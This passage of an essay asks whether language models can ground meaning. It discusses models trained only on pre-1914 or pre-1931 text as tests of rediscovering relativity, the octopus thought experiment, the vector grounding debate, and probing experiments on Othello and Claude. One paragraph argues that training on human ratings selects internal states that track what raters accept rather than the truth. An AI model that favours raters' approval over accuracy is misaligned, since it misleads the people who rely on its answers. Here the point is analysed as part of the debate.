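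The alternative is to train a model from scratch on historical text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* describes GPT-1914, which was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. It is about as large as GPT-2 (2019), and training it on commercial computers might have cost only $1,440, but its writing was less fluent and less cogent than real texts of the period. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on text that ends in 1913. The paper tests this model and similar ones on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, first by measuring how well each model predicts a description of the event and then by asking about the event directly. Results on the first test were generally consistent with the models' cutoff dates, but this was not enough to rule out leaks of later information.

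As of April 2026, the largest such model that its developers knew of was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares it with a model of the same design trained on the modern web. The modern model did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

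Levine and colleagues also tested whether historical models could learn to program in Python, a language that did not exist until about 1990, from a few examples in the prompt. The models wrote some correct programs, and larger models wrote more. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes text by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, but the task is far easier than discovering relativity.

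Old text makes poor training material. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so a computer has to transcribe scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, or 70% after simple cleaning. Modern transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. Later information still leaked into talkie's training. An earlier version reproduced facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one reproduces some details of the Second World War. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, its developers also had a current Claude model grade its answers. This grading adds both reinforcement and a modern teacher, which the 1904 experiment has to exclude.

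None of these three models could be used for Armstrong's test, because special relativity appeared in 1905, before all their cutoff dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a version with a cutoff of 1911, to test whether a model could find general relativity, which appeared in 1915, on its own. According to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), a project called Machina Mirabilis recently attempted this kind of test. But 1911 may be too late for a fair test, because in 1907 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, which some people regard as the hardest step.

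Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. Models learn by reducing errors, and in Einstein's day there was almost no error to reduce. Newton's theory failed only for a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. Like Armstrong, Zahavy thinks the data provide no pressure towards the better theory. Einstein reached his idea by imagining what someone in free fall would feel, and Zahavy concludes that such a leap needs a body or a simulation of one. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), which connects Zahavy's argument to Harnad's grounding problem, explains the leap differently. On its account, a theory can absorb small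 discrepancies, and new axioms become necessary only when a contradiction grows too large to resolve under the old rules.

Even a clean result would be hard to interpret. Thousands of physicists in 1904 had bodies, laboratories and grounded words, and almost none found relativity, so a model's failure to find it would not show that its symbols were ungrounded. If the model succeeded, this would show that the texts of 1904 contained enough to get to relativity. Armstrong would take that as proof of grounded understanding, but someone who thinks that text can never ground a symbol could take it as proof that finding relativity doesn't require grounding.

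### The octopus, and two replies

The best-known argument that language models cannot learn meaning comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In 2020 they imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the messages are about, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and replies in place of one speaker. It manages small talk well, but when the other speaker is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it has no useful answer because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

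Part of the octopus argument was a prediction about behaviour, which has not held up well, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that chatbots learned from far more text than the octopus did, including plenty of advice about bears. But then we can no longer use the example to tell from a system's answers whether it understands. The rest of the argument is a claim about what meaning is, which no performance, however good, could refute. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between words and a speaker's communicative intent, which concerns something outside language, and they hold that the words alone do not contain this relation.

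Harnad agrees that the models don't understand, but he has admitted to being surprised by how much they can do. He attributes this partly to regularities in language that emerge only at a very large scale. In *Representations on Representation*, a written dialogue with ChatGPT, he still holds that words depend on categories learned from experience. He suggests that language began when gestures that imitated actions gradually became arbitrary signs but kept their connection to these categories, and people then combined the signs into propositions. In his view, a language model has the propositions but lacks the categories. He also calls "representation" a weasel word, because in mathematics one formal object can represent another without anything in the system referring to the world.

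Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reach a more favourable conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish several senses of grounding and argue that the relevant one is whether internal states refer to things in the world. To explain reference, they adopt the teleological answer to the disjunction problem, with training as the selection process. They think language models can meet this condition in two ways. First, developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which depend partly on whether the answers are true. Second, in limited domains, predicting text may be enough to select states that track the world. On this view, neither a body nor a camera is necessary or sufficient for grounding.

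The first of these two routes has a weakness, because ratings depend on what raters believe. Suppose that raters are wrong about one question in twenty. A state that tracks their opinions earns a good rating every time, while a state that tracks the truth earns one 95% of the time. Selection then favours the state that tracks opinions, and its content is closer to "what the raters would accept" than to how things are. This problem is smaller when the test is whether a program runs or a proof checks, though selection then favours only what the test measures.

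Quigley and Maynard disagree with Mollo and Millière about what training has achieved. In their audit, language models match intended meanings fairly well and withstand small disturbances on linguistic tasks, but nothing has selected their internal mechanisms for success at tasks in the world. They limit this finding to models "without grounded interaction". That limit matters more now that developers train agents on whether they complete tasks. A model that operates a robot or a laboratory and learns from the results could pass the part of the audit that text-only models fail.

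### World variables inside a model

Researchers can test the claim behind Mollo and Millière's second route by looking for internal states that track the world and changing them. In the classic experiment, from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained a separate small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's activations. The probe misread about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on a model with random weights. A probe only shows a correlation, so they also altered the activations until the probe read a different position. The model's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal in the new position. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the training with seven language models and concluded that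 these too had learned the layout of the board.

Researchers at Anthropic did something similar with a commercial model in 2025. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The researchers found internal features for "Texas" that were active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with the features for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". The extraction theorems don't include this kind of test. Changing the internal variable changed the answer as a change of state should, so the model uses this variable rather than merely containing something that correlates with Texas. Harnad and Mollo disagree about whether the variable stands for the place or only for the role of the word "Texas" in human writing.

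Other experiments have found much less. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in New York. The model almost always gave valid turns, but the street map implied by its choices included streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. In 2025 Vafa's group trained a model on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their future positions very well. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

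The same study returned to Othello and found that a model trained to reconstruct the board often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged. This is compatible with Li's result, since a model may encode the whole board and still rely mainly on the part that matters for the next move when it learns something new. But it suggests that a successful probe can lead researchers to overestimate a model's grasp of the board.

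### Which theorem applies

Conant and Ashby's theorem is little help with a text predictor, since all it would require is that the best predictor's output be a function of the text so far. Computational mechanics fits much better. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\log_2 p(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

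An ideal next-token predictor therefore also has the right probabilities for everything that might follow. The causal states are the smallest memory that makes this possible.

A transformer doesn't have to store such a compact summary, but it may. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on strings from simple random processes with hidden states, and found that the activations encoded the posterior over the hidden states. In one process, different posteriors sometimes gave the same probabilities for the next token, but their encodings in the activations still differed.

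Here, though, the system state S is the rest of the text. Two states of the world that lead to the same text may share an internal state, however much they differ. If W is a feature of the world and the model has learned from nothing but text,

$$I(W;\text{weights}) \le I(W;\text{training text})$$

A model cannot contain information about how many coins are in a jar if nothing in its training text depends on the number. But this limit depends on everything the text implies, including what its writers didn't notice. The physics papers of 1904 may have implied much about relativity that no physicist had noticed, so the limit doesn't support Armstrong's plateau.

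The extraction theorems apply to a system trained to act if it does well at enough goals. If it sees only part of its surroundings, Nayebi's version applies instead. The theorems guarantee that the agent has a model of the environment in which it pursues those goals. An agent that has learned from a proof checker, for example, must encode how the checker responds to its steps. The theorems would guarantee a model of coconuts or gravity only if the agent's goals depended on them.
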